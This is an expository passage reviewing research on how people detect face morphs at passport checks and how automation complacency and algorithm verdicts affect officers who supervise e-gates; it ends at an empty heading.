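In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked 28 people at the University of York to play a passport officer on a computer. The participants compared a picture of a traveller with a photo in a passport frame, without having been told about morphs. They accepted 91% of photos of the traveller, 8% of photos of someone else, and 68% of photos that were an equal blend of the traveller and another person.

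A second group of 42 learned about morphs beforehand, saw examples and could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". This group accepted the equal blends as matches only 21% of the time. Some members spotted every equal blend, while others spotted only 14% of them.

The improvement depended a good deal on visible flaws in the morphs. The briefing told people to look for one of these flaws, a ghostly outline of a second face. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, repeated the work with morphs that lacked such flaws, and most of the benefit disappeared. People judging one photo at a time correctly said whether it was a morph 54% of the time, or 57% if they had first read some tips. Guessing would give 50%. In a training exercise with feedback after every answer, they chose the morph from a pair 51% of the time and did not improve.

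Those tasks resemble the work of a passport office. To imitate a border check, Kramer and colleagues had 47 students show printed photos to 1,410 strangers on a campus. Each stranger saw one photo, which showed the student, someone else or a blend of the two (a morph), and answered "Is the image a photo of me?" with no time limit. The strangers then read a page of tips about morphs and said whether they thought the photo was one.

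| Photo in the student's hand | Accepted as the student | Called a morph after the tips |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 83% | 36% |
| A blend of the student and someone else | 49% | 64% |
| Someone else | 16% | 44% |

The strangers accepted someone else's photo about as often as the Sydney officers did (16% compared with 14%), but they refused rightful holders much more often (17% compared with 6%). The comparison is loose because the photos and time limits differed.

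Few people noticed anything wrong with the morphs themselves. Before the tips, the students asked whether there was any reason not to accept the photo as ID. Of the 470 people looking at a morph, 15 (3%) mentioned computer manipulation or something like it, and 14 more said the face or hair looked strange.

An officer can stop a morph without recognising it as one, by deciding that the photo doesn't look enough like the traveller. About half the strangers did so, but they also refused 17% of true photos. Blending in the traveller's face roughly halved people's ability to tell a wrong photo from a true one. Counting a refusal as an alarm, the group averages give a d′ of about 1.95 for someone else's photo and about 0.98 for a morph.

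At an airport, morphing would cut the share of impostors stopped by more than half. If an officer could refuse only one honest traveller in 1,000, the simple signal detection calculation used earlier for masks predicts that an officer with these strangers' sensitivity would stop about 13% of ordinary impostors and less than 2% of morphs. By the same calculation, the Sydney officers, whose d′ was about 2.6, would stop about a third of ordinary impostors. These estimates are as rough as the ones for masks.

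The 49% is also an average over students whose morphs fooled anywhere from none to all of the strangers who saw them. Some of that spread is chance, because each student showed a morph to only ten people, but most morphs clearly resembled one of their two faces more than the other.

### Border guards and other specialists

The largest study of professionals, *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022), tested 469 people from identity-checking agencies in more than 40 countries, along with 103 students. In the first task, each person compared 400 pairs of photos, one trusted and one suspect, and decided whether the suspect photo was genuine or a morph. Many of the trusted photos came from a real e-gate's camera, so the task resembles what a monitoring officer sees if the screen shows the live photo next to the one on the chip. In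 the second task, 410 of the professionals judged 180 photos with nothing to compare them with, as someone handling a passport application might. They could zoom in and take breaks.

| Group | Two photos | One photo |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
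| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID experts | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 56.9% | not tested |

In the EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), second-line examiners were about 8 points ahead of first-line examiners, who do the routine checks. The most senior examiners, who form the third line in a central specialist unit, were only 5 points ahead of the first line. A summary of the study instead attributes the 8-point lead to the most senior examiners. Length of training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference.

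The border guards' figures come from 30 people, and the paper prints the same two percentages for a miscellaneous group of "others", so one of the two rows must be a copying error. The guards' row is probably the correct one. If it were wrong, the guards would need to have scored about 52% with two photos and 71% with one to fit the overall averages, but every other profession in the table did better with two.

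A more serious problem is that the tests contained many more morphs than genuine photos. The paper lists 384 pairs with a morph and 16 without, and 120 of the 180 single photos were morphs. Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the success rates on morphs and on genuine photos, which would correct for the imbalance. But the highest and lowest overall scores they report for each task correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 400 or 180. Dividing correct answers by total answers also gives their overall single-photo average of 59%, whereas their formula gives 56%. The reported percentages are therefore almost certainly the share of all answers that were correct.

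Someone who answered "morph" every time would then have scored 96% with two photos and 67% with one, more than the average of any group in the table. Habitually answering "genuine" would have lowered scores, which probably explains why some people scored below 25% on the first task, far worse than guessing. The face comparison experts' lead is too large to be due to chance, but they could have been better at spotting morphs, more willing to answer "morph", or both.

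With two photos, participants recognised about 63% of the morphs and called 37% of the genuine photos morphs, a d′ of about 0.7. With one photo, they recognised 65% of the morphs but also called 53% of the genuine photos morphs, a d′ of about 0.3. These d′ values are nearly the same as those Kramer and colleagues found among ordinary people on a British campus, which were 0.73 in the live task and between 0.2 and 0.4 for single photos. Although the two studies were very different, in both of them a trusted second image helped but people were still poor at the task. Even with two photos, officers who acted on every such suspicion would stop more than a third of honest travellers.

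Scores on the two-photo task rose steadily, from 58% in the first hundred pairs to 69% in the last, and Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that training would help. Participants may well have learned what to look for, but they also saw their score after each hundred pairs and could have discovered that answering "morph" more often raised it. The researchers acknowledge that this feedback may have biased the result. The evidence for working together is better. *Improving face morph detection with the pairs training effect* (Flack, 2023) found that people detected morphs more accurately in pairs than alone.

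### Newer morphs

Most of these experiments used morphs researchers made with conventional image software. Godage and colleagues describe a 2021 study that also included morphs from generative adversarial networks, a type of AI image generator. When shown a single photo, 14 people with long experience of morphs, including border-control specialists, judged it correctly about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for 42 inexperienced people. The AI-generated morphs were easier to spot than the conventional ones.

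Those scores are far above any in the larger study. The experienced group may have been that good, since its members knew morphs extremely well. The inexperienced group's result is less impressive than it looks, because the test had 75 morphs and only 15 genuine photos. If the percentages are shares of correct answers, answering "morph" every time would have scored 83%.

AI image generators have improved greatly since 2021. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that people could not tell such images from real photos even when they knew the face. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes people as highly error-prone at telling wholly synthetic faces from real ones. Neither paper tested morphs, which must resemble two particular people as well as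 look like real photos. But the flaws that gave away the AI-generated morphs of 2021 are unlikely to help officers for much longer, and without visible flaws an officer can only compare the photo with the traveller's face.

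## Why people stop checking a reliable machine

In the experiments on masks and passport photos, participants had to judge the faces they were shown. An officer watching a bank of e-gates must first decide whether to look closely at a face, knowing that the machine is checking it too. Studies of pilots and control-room staff suggest that people in this position often check too little because the machine usually works. Psychologists call this tendency automation complacency, and they disagree about whether it is a failing in the person or a sensible use of limited time.

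### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks that the designers could not automate and with making sure that the automation works.

A plant operator is poorly placed to judge a computer that was installed because it does the work better than a person. If the computer weighs more information than the operator can, and does it faster, the operator can't retrace its decisions and can only check whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task". Similarly, an officer can't follow how an algorithm scored two faces. The officer can only compare the faces and form a separate opinion, which may be less accurate than the algorithm's. The argument is weaker for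 masks, because the officer can use evidence that a face matcher ignores.

Bainbridge also expected operators to lose their skills. Manual skills fade without practice, and people learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results. The first operators of automated plants could rely on what they had learned before automation, but their successors would not have that experience. At a border, lost practice probably matters more for questioning travellers than for matching faces, since the Sydney passport officers did not get better at matching with experience.

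Bainbridge did not think people would keep a close watch on a machine that had run well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log is a weak remedy, because they can copy down a reading without taking it in. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. When a face matcher accepts a person in a mask, the failure is hidden, because the officer sees the same result as for an honest traveller.

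### The cockpit experiment

Complacency was already a familiar term in aviation. A 1976 coding manual for NASA's incident reports defined it roughly as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they wrongly assume all is well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that it affected performance, from two experiments that tested 40 people on a computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments.

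In that account, 24 adults did three tasks at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also watched four meters, which a computer monitored too. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the fault, a red light came on, and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If nobody reacted within ten seconds, the fault corrected itself.

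The researchers varied how many faults the computer missed:

| Arrangement | Faults missed by the computer in each ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2 of 16 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7 of 16 |
| Variable reliability | 2 of 16 and 7 of 16, alternately |

Each participant did four half-hour sessions. The instructions were to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the computer, which was not completely reliable, and catch any faults it missed. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting faults altogether.

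Both groups had spotted faults about equally well when they practised without the computer's help. Once the computer was helping, the variable group's detection rate rose above 80% after the first 40 minutes, while the constant group's stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in every ten-minute block except the first. When the computer stopped working, the constant group improved but never caught up.

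When the computer's reliability stayed constant, people supervised it no measurably better if it missed seven faults than if it missed two. The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter because they thought people form an early view of a machine and revise it only if something changes. The result doesn't show that people check less as a machine becomes more reliable, although the experiment may have been too small to detect such an effect.

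In Parasuraman and colleagues' second experiment, people had only the meters to watch. They caught the computer's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was constant. So people missed failures when they had other work to do at the same time, and automation alone did not make them inattentive.

The 1992 report describes another experiment, in which the computer took over one of the three tasks completely for ten minutes at a time. Participants did the other two and watched for small irregularities in how the computer was working. Afterwards they reported 50% of the irregularities in the joystick task, 40% of those in the meter task and 25% of those in the fuel task. These figures are low for people who had been asked to look, though only six people supervised each task and they may have forgotten some of what they noticed.

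### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed and brought together two lines of work. One was about complacency in people who monitor automatic systems. The other was about automation bias in people who use machines that give advice. Automation bias is usually described as following a machine's advice when one's own evidence points the other way, but researchers count two kinds of error under it:

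- An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. A gate accepts an impostor, no alert appears, and the officer does nothing.
- A commission error is acting on wrong advice. An officer sees that a traveller looks unlike the passport photo but lets them through because the gate reported a match.

Omission errors are hard to distinguish from complacency, since in both cases the person takes the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong and doesn't check for themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. People have limited attention, and when they have several tasks at once, they give less of it to the one a machine seems to be handling. Even someone who does look at the evidence may not think much about it if the machine has already supplied an answer.

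The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This bias occurred in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second officer who sees the same green light may not help.

Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026), a blog, summarises a systematic review, probably from 2012, of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction. The review found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If clinicians would get 20 cases in 100 wrong without advice, a 26% increase would bring the number to about 25. This is a moderate effect, and most of the errors in the example would have happened anyway. But clinicians normally have to make a decision about each patient, whereas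 an officer behind e-gates can let a traveller pass without making one.

### From the cockpit to a bank of gates

Most of this evidence comes from real or simulated cockpits and control rooms. The 1993 simulation resembles the monitoring officer's job in several ways, but some of the differences are large.

| Condition | Flight simulation | Ten e-gates |
|---|---|---|
| Competing work | Joystick and fuel tanks | Watchlist alerts, faults, one person per gate |
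| Pattern of reliability | Constant or alternating | Probably looks constant to the officer |
| What a missed case looks like | Green light stays on | Gate reports a match and opens |
| Time to react | 10 seconds | About 15 seconds, if that is how long a crossing takes |
| Machine failures | 2 or 7 every ten minutes | Unknown, probably very rare |
| Evidence of a failure | A pointer out of place | A mask, or a face slightly unlike its photo |

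The experiments probably resemble monitoring officers' work most closely in having competing tasks. The three principal tasks that inspectors listed for British monitoring officers all draw attention away from faces, much as the participants' instructions directed them to the joystick and the fuel. Officers also have to divide their attention among ten gates. The second experiment suggests that an officer who only compared faces would check far better, at least at first, since attention also fades over a long watch.

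An officer is also likely to see a gate as consistent. The errors officers see are mostly false rejects, which may make the gate look strict and lead them to trust its matches more.

Experience and instructions may not help much either. The Home Office tells monitoring officers that they are not machine minders. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, telling them this will do little to change where they look while the rest of the job stays the same.

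Two of the differences suggest that officers would do worse than the participants. The participants saw the computer fail at least twice every ten minutes, while an officer may work for months without knowingly seeing a gate accept an impostor. An out-of-place pointer is also much easier to recognise than a good mask. But officers have a professional duty and face real consequences, which may keep them more alert than laboratory volunteers.

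### Does complacency explain anything?

Some researchers reject the concept of complacency. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that looks like a scientific explanation. They object that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could show the explanation to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

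According to *Complacency*, a review by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, British investigators classified 75% of the track-worker accidents and near misses they examined, going back to 2005, under "complacency and over familiarity". In one near miss in 2015, a team walked back along a line that was open to trains. Everyone in the team agreed that they had been complacent, but they had also taken the same walk earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be safe again. That assumption explains more than the word "complacent" does, because it identifies what they had learned and why it misled them.

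The same review quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection, made in 2000, that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when their behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". An officer who misses a mask while dealing with a watchlist alert at another gate may have had too much to watch.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They argued that situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation are testable concepts that help predict how people perform in complex systems. Complacency is not one of the three, although trust is closely related to it.

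The 1993 study seems to withstand the objection that nothing could disprove it. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the two groups would start out level and then diverge, and the results could have shown otherwise. But they measured missed faults, not the self-satisfaction that the NASA manual described, so we learn how people behaved under certain conditions and very little about their state of mind. The objections are much more damaging when investigators start with an accident and infer complacency because somebody missed something.

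Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do. At a border, this would mean recording how often and for how long officers look at a face, and what else they are doing at the time.

In a more recent paper, *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise the habit of treating people as unreliable parts of a machine. They argue that systems often keep working because people depart from the plan and fill the gaps in it. They distinguish between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it, which may explain why the Home Office's procedures differ from the inspectors' list of main tasks. If officers are doing the job on the list, complacency is a poor explanation for their failure to look for impostors as well.

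Aviation researchers still use the idea of excessive trust. *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025), a thesis that draws on 496 incidents from NASA's reporting system, links it to complex systems that pilots don't fully understand. It also notes that pilots mostly regard automation favourably and that accident rates are falling. Incident reports can show how trust goes wrong but not how often, because they leave out the flights on which pilots trusted the automation and nothing happened.

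### When it makes sense not to look

Neville Moray also argued that it can be rational to check a reliable system only rarely. Each look takes time that could go to something else, so a person can reasonably ignore a machine if its failures are rare enough. A look is worth its cost when

p × d × V > c

where p is the chance that an accepted traveller is an impostor or is wearing a mask, d is the chance that a look would expose them, V is the value of stopping them, and c is the cost of looking.

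Suppose that a careful look takes three seconds and exposes half of impostors, and that one accepted traveller in 100,000 is an impostor. Suppose also that the border agency values stopping an impostor as much as ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, of an officer's time. These numbers are invented. The average benefit of a look is then 36,000 × 0.5 ÷ 100,000, or 0.18 seconds, much less than the three seconds it takes. Looking would be worthwhile only if at least one accepted traveller in 6,000 were an impostor.

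If stopping an impostor is worth 1,000 hours, the benefit of a look rises to 18 seconds and the officer should look. If the officer wrongly stops one honest traveller in 100 for five minutes, these false alarms add an average of three seconds to each look, but looking is still well worth it. Whether the officer should look therefore depends heavily on how much harm an undetected impostor might do, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

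Even an officer who wanted to look at every traveller couldn't do it. At ten busy gates, spending three seconds on each person would take two hours for every hour of crossings. The officer would have to skip at least half the travellers, and more when dealing with alerts and faults.

The officer's incentives may also differ from the agency's. The officer has to make the effort of looking and risks the embarrassment of stopping an honest traveller, while a missed impostor harms other people. The Home Office's promise not to blame officers for the gates' errors widens this difference.

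This argument affects how researchers should measure complacency. If complacency means checking too little, they need to know how much checking is enough. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modeled the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and applied the model to earlier results. People who worked with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time. Complacency should have made them worse, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit the pattern.

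Their model doesn't entirely support the rational defence either. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the border example it changes with the failure rate. A result in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues also counts against the defence. If the constant group missed more faults on the meters because it was saving effort for the joystick and the fuel, it should have done better at those tasks than the variable group. It didn't do significantly better, though with only 24 participants the experiment could have missed a small gain.

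The border calculation also assumes that the officer knows how often the machine fails, which is hard to judge even when the errors are visible. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid that was 75% or 90% reliable at first, then either stayed the same or became 5% or 10% less reliable without warning. Chance alone makes such changes hard to detect. Over 100 decisions, a 90% reliable aid makes about 10 errors and an 85% reliable one makes about 15, but either count could easily be three or four higher or lower.

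An officer at the gates has a harder problem, because an impostor who gets through leaves no visible error. Suppose an officer has supervised 30,000 crossings and never caught anyone. If the officer would have caught every impostor, this record is good evidence that fewer than one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor. But if the officer looks closely at only one traveller in ten and notices half of the impostors among them, the same record is compatible with a rate as high as one in 500. An officer who takes the clean record at face value will see even less reason to look closely, and so will be less likely to discover that impostors are getting through.

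## How the machine's verdict changes a person's judgement of a face

An officer who looks closely at a traveller coming through an e-gate usually knows the machine's verdict already, because the door is opening. To test how this knowledge affects judgement, psychologists have shown people pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different", with some of the labels wrong. These experiments covered only matching errors, so applying their results to masks and other spoofs requires inference.

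### Labels that people tried to ignore

In *Human-computer interaction in face matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) modelled their task on the screen a monitoring officer watches. Thirty students at the University of Kent judged 210 pairs of photos, of which only 15 showed two different people. Beside each pair was a green label reading "same", a red one reading "different" or a yellow one reading "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and asked them to ignore all the labels. A second group of 30 was given the same warning but told to check each pair carefully before answering.

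| Instruction and type of pair | Correct with a right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels: matches | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels: mismatches | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully: matches | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully: mismatches | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even the students who were trying to ignore the labels did better when the label was right than when it was wrong. Those who were checking the labels seem to have followed them more, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The bottom row shows the case closest to a gate accepting an impostor, a mismatched pair with a green "same" label. The students recognised 48% of these mismatches, compared with 69% when they saw no label.

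A third group of 30 students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they were also told after each answer whether they were right. Wrong labels appeared only in the last 70 pairs. In those pairs, accuracy on matches was 25 percentage points lower when the label was wrong than when it was right, and accuracy on mismatches was 39 points lower. The students probably trusted the labels because they had been right until then, and an officer who has watched a gate work for months might trust it for the same reason. The 39-point figure is weak evidence, though, because each student saw only one mismatch with a wrong label, which gives 30 judgements in total.

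None of the groups simply copied the labels. The students who were checking got 30% of the mismatches wrong even when the right answer was printed beside the faces.

### What a label changes

A label might draw people's attention away from the faces, or it might change how much resemblance they require before accepting that two photos show the same person. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations, because distraction would lower sensitivity, while a change of standard would shift the criterion.

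Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers at a biometric test centre in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, excluding those who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. Each volunteer rated 12 pairs of faces on paper, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Some saw no labels. For the rest, every pair had the label "same" for half the people and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

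| Label beside the pair | Matches accepted | Mismatches accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

The criterion clearly moved. With a "same" label, people accepted a weaker resemblance, so they accepted more pairs of both types. The effect was modest, with the average rating moving by only 0.39 of a point. The differences in sensitivity are small enough to be due to chance, but distraction would also lower d′, which dipped to 1.24, so people may have lost a little sensitivity as well.

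If a verdict moves only the criterion, an officer who sees a "match" verdict misses more impostors but also stops fewer honest travellers. The agency could in principle undo the change by telling officers to be more suspicious. The proportional loss in detections is larger for people who already require strong evidence before acting, as border officers must. For an officer with the Sydney passport officers' d′ of about 2.6 and the earlier limit of one honest traveller stopped in 1,000, the simple calculation gives a detection rate of about 31% of impostors. Moving the criterion by 0.11, the difference between no label and a "same" label in Maryland, would lower that to about 27%, a relative fall of 12%. At the volunteers' much laxer standard, the same move would reduce detections by only about 4% in relative terms.

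Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. Beforehand, 18% of those asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they did not trust it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Yet both labels swayed people equally. A colleague's opinion could therefore influence an officer about as much as the gate's result, which is a problem if the colleague is meant to provide a second check.

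People rely more on a label when part of the face is covered. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 150 people. For some of them, the researchers digitally covered the lower half of one face in each pair, as a surgical mask would. With uncovered faces, people accepted 16% of the mismatches labelled "different" and 21% of those labelled "same". With covered faces, they accepted 13% and 33%. Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people were just as confident in their ratings. A monitoring officer who sees a traveller as a small figure on a screen also sees little facial detail, and may rely more on the gate's verdict without feeling less confident.

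In a second study, with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told participants who saw the algorithm's decisions how often it was supposed to be right. Knowing that it could make mistakes reduced the extra influence that face coverings had given its decisions.

### Better than alone, worse than the machine

Modern algorithms make few errors and make them on particular faces, so labels that are wrong a fifth or half of the time imitate them poorly. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, imitated them more closely in five online experiments. They ran a real algorithm on a test of 168 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches. It made no mistakes, so in most of the experiments they created some by reversing its answers on the pairs nearest its threshold. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 with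 the algorithm's verdict on the screen. In all but one experiment they knew exactly how accurate the verdicts would be, and they were instructed to correct any that seemed wrong.

| Verdicts that people saw | Algorithm alone | People alone | People with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors in 84 | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Two errors in 84, with similarity scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
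| Six errors in 84 | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Six errors in 84, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Eight errors, on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Eight errors, on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 38 errors in 84 | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

People always did better with an accurate algorithm's help than without it, but always worse than the algorithm alone. In the top row, they made about 14 mistakes on average, while the algorithm made two. Even if they copied both of its errors, they must have overruled about 12 correct verdicts.

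Contrary to Carragher and Hancock's expectation, people did not beat the algorithm when its errors fell on easy pairs, which about 90% or more of people judge correctly on their own. Accuracy on those pairs fell when the wrong verdict appeared beside them. The worst algorithm did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, even in a repeat of the experiment where they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. People can apparently tell that a machine is bad when they have dozens of chances to notice. An e-gate's wrong matches are much rarer, and the officer doesn't normally learn about them.

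The comparison with the algorithm alone is a harsh test of a supervisor. Let e be the share of verdicts that are wrong, f the share of those errors that the person corrects, and s the share of correct verdicts that the person overrules. The person improves on the machine's accuracy only if

e × f > (1 − e) × s

With two errors in 84 verdicts, a person who corrects both but also overrules two of the 82 correct verdicts is no more accurate than the machine alone. The rarer the machine's errors, the fewer correct verdicts a person can overrule before doing worse than the machine. But this calculation gives every mistake the same weight, and a border agency might willingly delay several honest travellers to catch one impostor. The agency would find it more useful to know how many of the machine's errors people catch and how many honest travellers they stop in the process.

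There is less evidence on the machine's errors, because an accurate algorithm makes few. In the experiment with two errors in 84, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on mismatches and 5 points on matches. Each average comes from only two pairs of faces.

### Trust and differences between people

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked whether people who trust the machine work better with it. They gave 160 Americans 40 pairs of faces to judge alone and 40 to judge with the help of verdicts that were right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. Before seeing the verdicts, 130 people had said they trusted the system to help them and 30 had said they did not. Those who trusted it typically improved by 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for those who did not.

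People who trusted the system did worse on its two errors than people who distrusted it. Without advice, both groups averaged about 1.6 correct answers on the two difficult pairs. When shown a wrong verdict, those who distrusted the system averaged 1.33 and those who trusted it averaged 1.06. Trust improved overall scores because 38 of the 40 verdicts were correct, but it made people worse at catching the machine's errors, which is the reason for having a supervisor. An agency that chose officers by their overall accuracy with the machine might therefore pick the people least likely to catch its mistakes.

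Fifteen of the 160 people got all 40 pairs right, accepting every correct verdict and rejecting both wrong ones. Some luck was probably involved, since a person who is usually right 95% of the time will score 40 out of 40 about once in eight attempts. The 74 people who at least equalled the algorithm had also been better on their own, averaging 86% compared with 79% for the others. But eight of them matched the algorithm's 95% by accepting every verdict, and another eight did so by correcting both errors but overruling two correct verdicts.

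People's confidence in their own ability was not reliably related to their accuracy, so they can't easily identify themselves as good supervisors. Most also expected to be less accurate with the machine's help than the machine was alone. They knew it was right 95% of the time, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help, and only 12 of the 160 expected to beat it.

Trust also grew with use. Of the 30 people who had not trusted the system at the start, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. They had used it for only 40 pairs, with no feedback on their answers. Officers who work beside e-gates for years may well come to trust them more than most volunteers do.

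### A verdict or a score

An e-gate reduces its similarity score to a match or a rejection. Showing the officer the score might help, because a borderline match deserves more doubt than a strong one. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, under more realistic conditions than most studies. They assembled 160 pairs of men's faces in roughly the ethnic proportions of London and made only 16 of the pairs mismatches. They used a real algorithm's answers without adding errors. The algorithm got every pair right, and the participants, all Londoners, knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier tests.

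Each person judged a pair of faces first without the algorithm's output and then with it. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody got every pair right, even though the algorithm did. The group that saw only the verdict was more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches. This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the judgements people made before they saw the verdict on that pair.

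Mueller and colleagues conclude that a verdict shown without a score can bias people towards accepting a match. Their last experiment suggests a slightly different explanation. When 111 people judged the same pairs without an algorithm, they leaned towards "match" about as much as the group shown only verdicts had. Only the group shown scores leaned less. A long run of matches may therefore create the bias by itself, and seeing scores may reduce it. The comparison is imperfect because the people without an algorithm had already rated every pair for similarity.

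When people saw the algorithm's score, they became much more confident if it was far from the threshold and changed their minds less if it was close. When they saw only the verdict, their judgements shifted by about the same amount whatever the score. An officer who could see the score might therefore look again at a lookalike who had only just passed. But a good mask or print gets a high score, which could make the officer less likely to check it.

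This study couldn't test whether scores help people reject bad advice, because the algorithm was always right. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* tested this in the last of its three experiments. Adding similarity ratings improved performance marginally and made people more certain of their decisions, but it did not help them dismiss wrong predictions. Carragher and Hancock had also found no reliable benefit from scores in their second experiment.

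The same paper is unusual in using an algorithm that made its own mistakes. It misjudged 14 of the 198 pairs it could process, and 11 of the 14 were pairs of Arab faces, which made up only half the test. In the first experiment, 94 students judged 192 pairs. They had no advice in one block and saw the algorithm's predictions in the other three, where they were told it was 95% accurate, told it was 70% accurate or given no figure. The predictions were about equally accurate in all three. People improved most when they saw the predictions without an accuracy figure, which suggests that disclosing the figure does not necessarily help them use the machine well. In a second experiment, varying the share of mismatched pairs changed which answer people leaned towards but not how well they did.

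In all three experiments, people did significantly worse on face pairs when the algorithm's prediction was wrong than when it was right. Part of that gap probably comes from the faces, because pairs that an algorithm gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. As a group, people did not outperform the algorithm, although some individuals did.

### With two seconds to look

Officers at a busy bank of gates also have very little time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 Americans 78 difficult pairs of faces, a third of them for two seconds each, a third for five and a third for ten. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the verdict of an algorithm they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again without seeing the faces again.

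Seeing the algorithm's verdict raised people's average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The gain was larger when they had seen the faces for two seconds than for ten, which left final accuracy nearly equal, at 77.6% and 79.8%. They were still much less accurate than the algorithm.

When the verdict was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% in relative terms after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people under more time pressure would accept more of the algorithm's errors. The smaller drop at ten seconds fits that prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two wrong verdicts at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

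The paper's counts of changed answers show that people were poor at telling good advice from bad. Before seeing the verdict, they judged about 67% of the pairs correctly where the algorithm was right, but only about 45% where it was wrong, a figure calculated from the reported drops. When they disagreed with the verdict, they switched to it about 49% of the time if it was right and 40% if it was wrong. Their own confidence was the main influence on whether they switched. They changed their answer on about a third of the pairs where they had been guessing and on 7% of those where they had felt certain, and these shares were nearly the same for right and wrong verdicts.

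### Why two checks don't simply multiply

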